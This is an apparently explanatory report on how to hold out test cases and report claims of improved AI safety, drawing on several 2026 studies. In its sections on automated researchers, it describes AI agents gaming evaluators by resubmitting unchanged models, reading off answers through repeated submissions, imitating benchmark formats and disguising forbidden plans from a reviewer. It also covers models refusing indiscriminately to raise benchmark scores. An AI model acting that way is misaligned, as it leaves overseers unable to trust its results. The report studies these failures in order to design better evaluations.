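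Latif and colleagues call the test set "development-exposed". They never trained on its prompts or used them for routine validation, but they scored earlier experimental runs on them. Two of those runs, one with the pull towards the starting weights and one without it, showed no benefit after about 100 rounds. The researchers then raised the training budget to 300 rounds. Because the test results had influenced the training, the 200 prompts were no longer strictly a held-out set.

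This biases the comparison with the original model, because the researchers could keep revising their method after seeing test results while the original model stayed fixed. But selection alone probably can't explain the whole improvement. The interval implies a standard error of about one point, so the best of ten ineffective models would on average appear about 1.6 points safer, and the best of 100 only about 2.6. The comparison between ESPG and the same method without the pull towards the starting weights is somewhat less affected by this bias, since both benefited from the larger budget. In that comparison, ESPG was 3.8 points safer, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.1.

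The researchers also chose their main measurement after seeing results on these prompts. They had first tested the models twice with one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next word. Although the recorded settings were the same, the two runs ranked the models differently:

| Share of unsafe responses | First run | Second run | Eight sampled responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
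| Original model | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| ESPG | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| ESPG without the pull | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |

The figures for the second run use a majority vote over five verdicts on each response. A researcher who reported only that run could have presented GRPO as the best method. To address this, Latif and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, which gives a more reliable estimate. But ESPG's advantage over the original model was only 1.0 to 1.5 points in the earlier runs, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the change of measurement. The rates aren't strictly comparable, partly because more than a quarter of the original model's responses in the second run had no final answer.

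New test prompts would remove the doubt about reuse, but the result could still come from a lucky training run, because the researchers trained only one model with each method. The same LLM judge also provided the training rewards and the test verdicts, so the model trained with ESPG may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Latif and colleagues call for independent test sets, more training runs and independent judging to confirm the result.

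## How should test cases be held out, and do safety gains survive on them?

Latif and colleagues lengthened their training because of results on 200 test prompts, so those prompts were no longer a held-out set. The remedy is to test the final version on new cases. How well this works depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones and on whether anyone uses the results to make further choices. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, safety gains carried over to new tests when the search for a better method had used several benchmarks, but mostly disappeared when it had used only one.

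### Five ways to hold out cases

Developers can choose among five procedures, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Procedure | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Fitting a version to particular cases | Near-copies of a prompt can fall on both sides |
| Nested cross-validation | Choosing settings on the cases that then test them | Near-copies again, and choices that nobody can repeat in every round |
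| Split by template or attack family | Fixes that work for only one wording or one kind of attack | One author or generator may have written all the families |
| Different benchmark | Quirks of one source, format or grader | Developers may choose between versions by their scores on it |
| Private set, run once by someone else | Reuse, and leaks of prompts or results to the developer | The set may be small or share the tuning set's flaws |

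Suppose the 40 prompts of the running example come from eight templates, with five prompts each. If the developer tunes on a random 20 and tests on the other 20, each template has about a 95% chance of appearing in both halves. A fix that works only for those eight templates would pass the test.

Nested cross-validation makes better use of few cases. Suppose the developer has 40 labelled transcripts and wants to choose the best of 12 layers for a deception probe, and also to estimate the probe's accuracy:

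1. Divide the transcripts into five outer folds of eight, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other 32 into four inner folds, and use them to cross-validate a probe on each layer.
3. Pick the layer with the best score and refit its probe on all 32 transcripts.
4. Test that probe on the eight transcripts set aside.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average the five results.

This takes 245 fits, compared with 60 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation of 12 layers, but no transcript is used both to choose a probe's layer and to test that probe. The same precaution applies to the feature selection described earlier.

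Nested cross-validation is much less useful for changes to the model itself, because the developer would have to repeat all of development in every round, and someone who has read the harmful responses in one round can't forget them in the next. Blum and Hardt describe a similar obstacle in machine-learning competitions, where the organisers receive only answers and so can't retrain a contestant's method on a different split.

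To split by family, the developer keeps all prompts from one template on the same side of the split, for example by tuning on four of the eight templates and testing on the other four. This test is more demanding, but its effective sample size may be little more than four. Testing on a different benchmark is more demanding still, because its prompts usually have different authors and often a different format and grader.

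With a private set, an outside tester writes or collects the prompts, runs the final version once and reports the result. Running it only once is important because a developer who revises a failed version and has it retested has started using the private set to guide development, and each retest is another chance to pass by luck.

### Splits by prompt family

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that holds out whole categories of request for testing. The agent starts from one example of unsafe behaviour and proposes categories of request that might trigger the same behaviour, which the paper calls "hypotheses". For each hypothesis, it generates 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. It trains on most of the hypotheses, validates on other requests from those same hypotheses, and keeps about a tenth of the hypotheses for a final test. Ten rounds of five or six hypotheses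 leave only five or six for that test, or 100 to 120 harmful requests.

For sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), the model trained by the agent failed on 5.3% of the harmful requests from the held-out hypotheses. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, it failed 42.0% of the time, down from 68.0% before training. The two tests measure somewhat different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a developer who had seen only the 5.3% might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Held-out families aren't always harder. In the same study, a model trained with a simpler method failed on 19% of the validation requests for one type of jailbreak and 12.7% of those from new hypotheses.

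Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, tested a system that adds safety instructions, stored lessons and a risk classifier to an agent and revises them as the agent completes tasks. On one of their two benchmarks, the validation tasks used the same six scenarios as the tuning tasks but different attack tools, while the test tasks came from four new scenarios. They split the other benchmark at random.

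On the 300 test tasks from both benchmarks, the share of unsafe outcomes was 74.7% for the unprotected agent, 24.3% with a fixed risk classifier and 7.7% with the full system. The full system's rate was higher on the tuning tasks, at 14.0%, partly because that figure includes early tasks, before the system had learned much. There was no sign that the gains were confined to the tuning tasks. But the overall test figure combines 200 tasks in new scenarios with 100 from the random split, so it doesn't measure performance in new scenarios alone.

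A 2026 experiment shows how misleading a single prompt can be. It tested a widely used scenario, published by Scheurer and colleagues in 2024, in which a model under pressure can make an illegal insider trade. The experimenters wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups. They ran each version 100 times on every model and counted how often the model went along with the trade.

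| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No violations on any version |
| Llama 2 | More violations on longer prompts, with nothing special about the published one |
| Qwen 3 | None on much shorter versions, about 30% on slightly shorter ones |
| Llama 3.3 | More than 85% on the published prompt, 1% on shorter versions |

Some newer models did worse on the published wording and on versions of similar length, whereas the usual worry about a published test is that models will learn the right answers and look too safe. The experimenters suspect that the prompt had entered the training data, though they leave the cause open. Scheurer and colleagues had marked their data with a string intended to keep it out of training sets. Length could also explain the result, because a much shorter prompt may put less pressure on the model even if it is meant to say the same thing.

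Whatever the cause, running the published prompt 100 times would have given a poor estimate of the behaviour, however precisely it measured the response to that one wording. All 200 versions belong to one family, so a developer who tunes on any of them should keep the others out of the test set. The test set then needs several unrelated scenarios, preferably unpublished, each in several wordings and lengths.

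### Rules that limit what each query reveals

New cases are expensive, so researchers have also looked for safe ways to reuse old ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, note that people reuse held-out data for many purposes besides picking a winner, such as adjusting settings or deciding when to stop training. Each use reveals something about the held-out cases, and later versions can then be fitted to it. They propose putting a program between the developer and the held-out set. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, works roughly as follows:

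1. The developer submits a quantity to check, such as the harm rate of a new version.
2. The program computes its average on the tuning set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two averages are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more.
4. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out average with some random noise added.

(The introduction to the paper describes the noisy value as the average on the training set. This seems to be a slip, since the developer already knows that average.)

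The noise makes the answers hardly depend on any single held-out case, a property called differential privacy. A developer can therefore learn little about particular cases, even by asking many cleverly chosen questions. The number of questions the program can answer reliably grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of the number of cases.

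Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler counting argument. Suppose a developer runs 100 pass-or-fail checks and lets the results guide the next version. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final version. But if the developer agrees to stop after two failures, there are at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 sequences. For a version fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the harm rate measured on n independent cases has at most a 2 × exp(−0.02n) chance of differing from the true rate by more than 10 percentage points. Multiplying this by the number of sequences gives a bound that holds for whichever version the developer ends up with.

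| Use of the held-out set | Possible sequences of answers | Cases that guarantee an error within 10 points, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| One final test | 1 | 185 |
| 100 checks, at most two failures | 5,051 | 611 |
| 100 checks, any number of failures | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 3,650 |

These are worst-case figures, and most developers would need fewer cases. But they show why a check with few failures requires few extra cases, since an answer the developer already expected provides little information.

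Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a similar rule for leaderboards, to resist attacks such as the one that uses random lists of answers. If a new submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the old score.

Suppose the developer in the running example uses a step of five percentage points. The board first shows the old version's harm rate of 25%, then the new version's 10%. A later version with three harmful responses out of 40 has a rate of 7.5%, but the board still shows 10%. Only a rate below 5%, meaning at most one harmful response, would change it. A developer who adds sentences to the model's instructions one at a time would therefore get no credit for the small, lucky effects that would otherwise add up.

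With a five-point step, the published rate can fall only about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits. The possible error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas it can grow with the square root on a leaderboard that publishes every score. Blum and Hardt's simulated attack biased the Ladder's scores only slightly. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method.

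The Ladder has a loophole if one contestant can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, for yes-or-no classification, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents that share their findings would pose the same problem if each agent had its own Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one Ladder for each rank on the board instead, so the number of accounts doesn't matter.

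Neither method makes a test of 40 prompts safe to reuse freely. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires more than 4,000 cases to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the leaderboard is within 20 points of the truth after 100 submissions. Both methods also assume that the held-out cases are drawn independently from the population that matters, so they limit overfitting to a test but can't correct one that is too narrow.

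### Ten alignment failures and a hidden benchmark

The August 2026 experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tried several of these precautions on a large scale. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and hallucination. For each failure, the agents worked on one small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any result, train the model for about 30 minutes and submit it to a separate evaluator. The teams proposed between 44 and 221 methods per failure.

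Each failure had three to five tuning benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that scored 80% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This forced the agents to look for methods that worked on all the benchmarks.

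The agents knew the names of the tuning benchmarks but never saw the test examples. For each failure, another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, in files only the evaluator could open.

| Failure | Possible improvement achieved on the tuning benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
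| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another kind of jailbreak and another grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, other occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the tuning data |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
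| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

Chen and colleagues report these percentages for the best method on each leaderboard. For privacy and power seeking, the hidden cases came from a benchmark that the agents had also tuned on, so those two tests were closer to a split by family.

Chen and colleagues first used the hidden benchmark to compare the untrained model with the model produced by the top method on each tuning leaderboard. The hidden scores had played no part in choosing these methods, so this was a held-out test. The trained model did better on all ten failures. If the methods had been as likely to make the model worse as better, the chance of this result would have been 1 in 1,024.

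The researchers then chose one method per failure to test on larger models and in realistic conversations. They picked whichever of the leaderboard's leading methods scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. The chosen method's score on it therefore had some best-of-many bias. The bias was probably small, since for at least seven failures they chose among only the top three methods. With three equally good methods and 200 cases, about the average size of their benchmarks, the best score would be roughly three percentage points too high.

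Petri was the final test because the researchers had not used its results to choose anything. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, then a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The scenarios shared no format or text with the benchmarks. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the method afresh to each of several models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

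For two failures, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from lower down the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method:

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The middle method did almost as well as the winner. This could be luck, if the best tuning scores were high largely because they were picked from many, or it could reflect a real limit on what half an hour of training can achieve. Chen and colleagues regard the question as open, since they tested only four methods for each failure. The lowest-ranked method on the leaderboard provides a rough null baseline. Training with it made deception worse, so training alone can't explain the winner's improvement on deception.

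Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers to compare with the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas covered. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which introduces best-of-many bias, and the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

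The safety gains also came with worse instruction following, which the safety tests could not detect. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, however, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

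Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time using Petri scores to guide the search. The best of more than 50 attempts reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the tuning set in that experiment, so the model needs a fresh test before the 65% can support the same kind of claim.

### Tuning on one benchmark

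Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety of tuning benchmarks mattered by giving one team only one benchmark for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in the text a model processes). The team's winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that the team had never used. The negative figure means that the model became worse on that benchmark.

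The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents and giving each team a different benchmark. The median agent's best method achieved 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the possible improvement, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then gave each team's winner three tests from the jailbreak suite that the team had not tuned on. One score rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

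That average is hard to interpret because one of the three tests measured how often the model answered harmless requests, so a gain in refusing harmful requests could have offset a loss in helpfulness. But two of the three scores fell, and at least one of those must have been on a test of harmful requests, so the teams hadn't found a general defence against jailbreaks.

A single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing indiscriminately. On HarmBench, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. A held-out set of harmful requests would not have revealed this problem, because a model that refuses everything does just as well on new harmful requests as on old ones.

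### Resubmission and other cheating

The evaluator returned a new score for every submission, so agents could benefit from resubmitting an unchanged model. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search the records of 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

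Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor counts only the cases it detects. Human researchers can do the same thing without thinking of it as cheating, by training with several random seeds and reporting the best result. A Ladder would have removed much of the incentive, because a rerun would have changed the reported score only if it beat the previous best by a full step.

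### The earlier weak-to-strong study

Anthropic had already seen gains shrink on new tasks in a study from April 2026. It concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

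A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days on the task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97.

The agents had tuned their methods on the task of judging which of two chat responses people prefer. On new tasks, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

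These tasks were new to the methods but not strictly held out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues allowed the methods' numerical settings, but not the methods themselves, to be adjusted for each new task. The 0.94 and 0.47 therefore measure how well a method can work after some further tuning.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in their examples. The results of 0.97, 0.94, 0.47 and "no significant gain" therefore should not be read as coming from a single method. The production trial tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring answers, so it is weak evidence that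 the others would fail too.

The agents could also inflate the tuning score itself, because they could submit as many answers as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the correct answers by changing their answer on one case, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

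Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Limiting the information in each reply would defend more directly against reading off the answers. On a large test, changing one answer moves the score by far less than a sensible Ladder step, so the reply would stay the same.

### When the held-out set has the same flaw

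A held-out set can't reveal a flaw it shares with the tuning set. In the weak-to-strong study's mathematics task, the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In the coding task, agents worked out which language model had written each solution and how often that model was right.

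Wen and colleagues prepared test sets meant to differ from the training data, with mathematics problems from another source and harder coding problems. Methods that exploited such shortcuts still did well on these sets. A plausible reason is that the researchers built the training and test sets in much the same way, so both contained the shortcuts.

The same could happen to the developer with 40 prompts. Suppose the LLM judge marks any response that opens with a warning as safe. A new version that learns to open with a warning and then give the harmful instructions anyway would score well on the 40 prompts, and equally well on 400 new ones graded by the same judge. Using more held-out prompts would reduce the sampling error in the score but wouldn't correct the judge's mistake.

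A real check would need prompts from other authors, a different grader, and people to read a sample of the responses. A null baseline can also expose a flaw in the held-out set directly. The developer could add a warning to the start of each of the old version's responses and have the judge score them again. If the harm rate fell, the judge would be crediting the warning, because the instructions after it would be unchanged.

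## What should a report of improved safety state?

If a developer reports only that its model gives 60% fewer harmful responses, readers can't tell whether the test had 40 prompts or 40,000, or whether the developer tried one version or twenty. Researchers have written several lists of what to publish about such tests, but they designed the lists for other claims, so a developer reporting a safety improvement has to combine them and fill some gaps.

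### What the existing standards cover

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) gives a 32-item checklist for scientific studies whose conclusions depend on how well a machine-learning model performs. The checklist would apply to a study that cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that a language model represents deception internally. It draws on three older checklists, including TRIPOD, which covers prediction models in health research.

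*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how model reports should cover benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Developers publish these reports, also called system cards, with new models. Kaur's preprint of July 2026 adds a template for red-team tests in which testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour but found none.

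All three are advice. Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which items are relevant, although a journal could require the checklist for publication. The EU's AI Act, however, is a law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act.

The three lists differ most on whether a developer must disclose how the tested version came about:

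| | REFORMS | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and uncertainty | Number of cases in each class and each part of the data; uncertainty estimates and their method | Number of test items and of runs; a confidence interval or similar measure | Exact counts of trials and harmful results; correlation between trials; upper limits |
| Baseline | Reasons why the baselines are appropriate | Human performance, or another comparison with an explanation | How often the same procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one |
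| Separation of tuning from testing | How the researchers split the data and kept test cases out of training | No separate criterion | Results on held-out families of attack |
| Number of variants tried | All models trained, and how the researchers chose the one they report | No separate criterion | No field |

REFORMS is the most useful of the three on tuning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* argued that earlier checklists and model cards failed to address leakage, and REFORMS has a section on it. Researchers have to explain, for example, how they kept several samples from one patient on the same side of the train-test split. The equivalent for a safety test is to keep prompts from one template together. Kapoor and colleagues also warn about weak baselines. A developer who spent a month adjusting the new version's instructions and no time on the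 old version's should disclose that, because the comparison favours the new version.

STREAM's gaps are more understandable for the tests it covers. A model that has trained on the questions of a weapons benchmark will score higher and look more dangerous, which errs on the side of caution. In a test of harmful behaviour, by contrast, training on the prompts makes the model look safer. A developer who uses STREAM to support a claim of improved safety therefore also has to report whether the cases were held out and how many versions came before the final one. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to overfit benchmarks of general ability, and they think the same could happen with safety.

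STREAM is stronger on interpretation. To fully meet its criteria, a developer must state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, whether staff chose those thresholds before running the test, and how long they had to consider the results before release.

McCaslin and colleagues also warn against relying on comparisons with other models, since a series of them can hide a worrying absolute level. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models on chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human expert scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found the model ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. A claim of improved safety has the same weakness if it gives only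 the change, because a model that halves its predecessor's 40% harm rate still responds harmfully one time in five.

### A template for red-team results

Kaur's template has 22 fields, which the developer fills in separately for each category of harm. The following matter most when the claim is that one version is safer than another:

| Field | Mistake that it helps readers detect |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | Counting related attempts as separate trials |
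| Number of trials and of harmful results, in the same unit | Dividing harmful prompts by responses, or the reverse |
| Responses per prompt, and how strongly they correlate | Overstating the effective sample size |
| Smallest detectable effect, fixed beforehand | Choosing a target after seeing the result |
| Power to detect that effect | Treating a weak test as reassurance |
| Results on held-out attack families | Fixing only familiar attacks |
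| Success against a model known to be unsafe | Using a test that would miss the harm |

A report needs to define a trial with particular care when a person or program adapts its attacks. An expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, basing each on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. Kaur thinks the most likely way for testers to misuse the method in their own favour is to count adaptive prompts as separate trials.

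The last field in the table is a positive control. Unlike a null baseline, it gives the result to expect when the harm is there to be found. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent attempts all fail, the odds shift towards the model being acceptable by a factor of

[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]ⁿ

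If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5, and five independent failures by 7.6. Developers often report an attack's success rate, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the attack's results differ between safe and unsafe models.

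A laboratory already holds the counts that the template requires, but Kaur is optimistic in writing that it also holds the data for every other field. Kaur acknowledges that q₀ is hard to estimate. Another field requires comparing the test prompts with each kind of real use, including attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A small developer may have to leave such fields empty.

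The template also describes one model at a time. To compare two versions, a developer would fill it in for each and also report how many prompts improved and how many got worse, since the paired test depends on those counts.

### What developers have published

Safety reporting was inconsistent in mid-2024. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard. Sixteen reported at least some quantitative safety results, and 11 of these used undisclosed data. The most common public test was TruthfulQA, used in eight releases. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores have a strong positive correlation with general capability. Röttger and colleagues also catalogued 144 public safety datasets, the smallest of which had 40 prompts, the same number as the running example.

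A year later, the most detailed reports were better but inconsistent. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 of STREAM's criteria. Each of 16 criteria was met partly or fully by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria, with the best-documented test meeting five of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report and 11 of 23 in the Claude report.

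For one virology test that all three developers used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals. Each company could improve its reporting by adding what the others included. The three researchers also co-authored STREAM, which came out after these reports, so the gaps depart from the researchers' recommendations but don't break any promise the companies had made. The researchers chose these reports because they were unusually detailed, so typical practice was probably worse.

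The virology test also shows how an unreported detail can affect a comparison with a predecessor. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no more capable in this area. OpenAI had used a format with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but a reader who saw only the matching scores could have missed a real increase in a dangerous capability.

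Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from 2023 to May 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one reported outcome included the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. This was presumably the Claude 2 card's 4 harmful prompts out of 328, which Kaur discusses at length. None of the nine gave the information about correlated trials needed to interpret such a rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details to a separate paper, so the finding is hard to check.

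Some reporting has since improved. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of serious flags for both the new model and its predecessor on the same coding tasks, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. Flags fell by 53%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. OpenAI also ran both models for the comparison instead of taking the predecessor's score from an older card. Anthropic's summary states that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, but not by how much, and readers would need the underlying counts to calculate a similar interval.

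### What preregistration can fix

A developer can preregister a test by recording the plan before running it, either publicly or with a trusted outsider. In one of STREAM's example answers, a developer tells government institutes in Britain and the United States in advance which results would move its model into a higher risk category. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

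To support a claim of improved safety, the plan should first fix the test cases, the number of responses to each and the scoring rule. A developer who wants to keep the prompts private can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. The hash is a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the file. The developer can later show the file to an auditor, who can check it against the published hash.

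The plan should also give the smallest effect of interest, since the number of prompts needed depends on it. Suppose the developer decides that a fall of less than 10 percentage points would not justify the change. If about a quarter of verdicts differ between versions, as in the running example, the developer needs about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall, and would know before starting that 40 were too few.

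The plan should also specify the null baseline and the statistical test. Otherwise, the developer could try several of each and report the most favourable combination.

Finally, the plan needs a stopping rule. Suppose a change has no effect, and the developer adds prompts in large, equal batches, tests for significance after each batch and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% with up to five checks and 25% with up to 20. The developer can avoid this by testing once, after a fixed number of prompts, or by using a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks.

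Preregistration can't make a poor measure valid. If the judge marks any response with a warning as safe, a preregistered test will repeat the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate failure from statistical error. For example, a probe may recover a concept from a network's activations, but that isn't evidence that the network uses the concept.

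Registration also doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying out the plan. Gringras preregistered a study but collected some responses from the wrong version of Gemini. A plan can change for good reasons, and McCaslin and colleagues accept this as long as the developer acknowledges the change.

A dishonest developer could run the test in private and register the plan only if the result looked good, and a public timestamp can't rule this out. Kaur recommends independent evaluation as well as preregistration because an outside tester can prevent this by writing the prompts and withholding them until the final version is fixed.

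### Objections to stricter reporting

The full set of requirements can wait for a confirmatory test on new cases. Much early work consists of quick tests, most of which lead nowhere, and registering each of them would waste time. A developer can explore freely without announcing that a model is safer. An exploratory result worth publishing needs little more than the counts, the number of versions tried and a label that marks it as exploratory.

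Even a formal report need not take much work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria, many of them only a few sentences long, and provide a three-page template. Kapoor and colleagues admit that another checklist may seem burdensome, but point to repeated errors across many fields. In one review they cite, 45 of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes reported only how well the model fitted the data used to build it.

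Another objection is that publishing a test can make it useless, because developers may train on the prompts, deliberately or not. Some prompts are also dangerous to publish. These are good reasons to keep most of a test private, but not to withhold the number of cases, the counts or the scoring rule. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example can give outsiders a good idea of a private test while preserving many of the benefits of secrecy. Under STREAM, the developer may black out sensitive parts of the example and should state whether it is typical. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

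The most serious objection to long checklists is that people can fill them in without thinking. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. The researchers could not get the data for 1,669 of them, or 93%. All of these papers would have met a checklist requirement that asked only for a statement about data sharing.

Some evidence suggests that checklists can help. About half the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, included code and data. In 2019 the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to more than 75%. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of the rise came from the checklist.

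The wording of the questions probably matters. McCaslin and colleagues tried to ask specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than vague ones, such as how the developer made the test. Numbers are better still where they are available, because anyone who has the paired counts can recompute the p-value, whereas a developer can tick a box marked "statistically rigorous" without having done anything. A complete report can still describe a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that meeting their standard is no evidence that a model is safe.

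### A report on the 40 prompts

Suppose the developer in the running example tested only one new version, never tuned on the 40 prompts, and ran no further checks. The prompts came from eight templates. An honest report could fit into a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions compared | Old version and one new version, from a single training run |
| Test cases | 40 prompts from eight templates, one response per prompt from each version |
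| Scoring | Same rule for both versions, with no check by a second grader |
| Counts | Harmful responses: 10 of 40 before, 4 of 40 after. Eight prompts improved, two got worse and 30 kept the same verdict |
| Size of the change | Harm rate down 15 percentage points; 95% interval from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 31, assuming independent prompts |
| Statistical test | Exact paired test, two-sided p = 0.11 |
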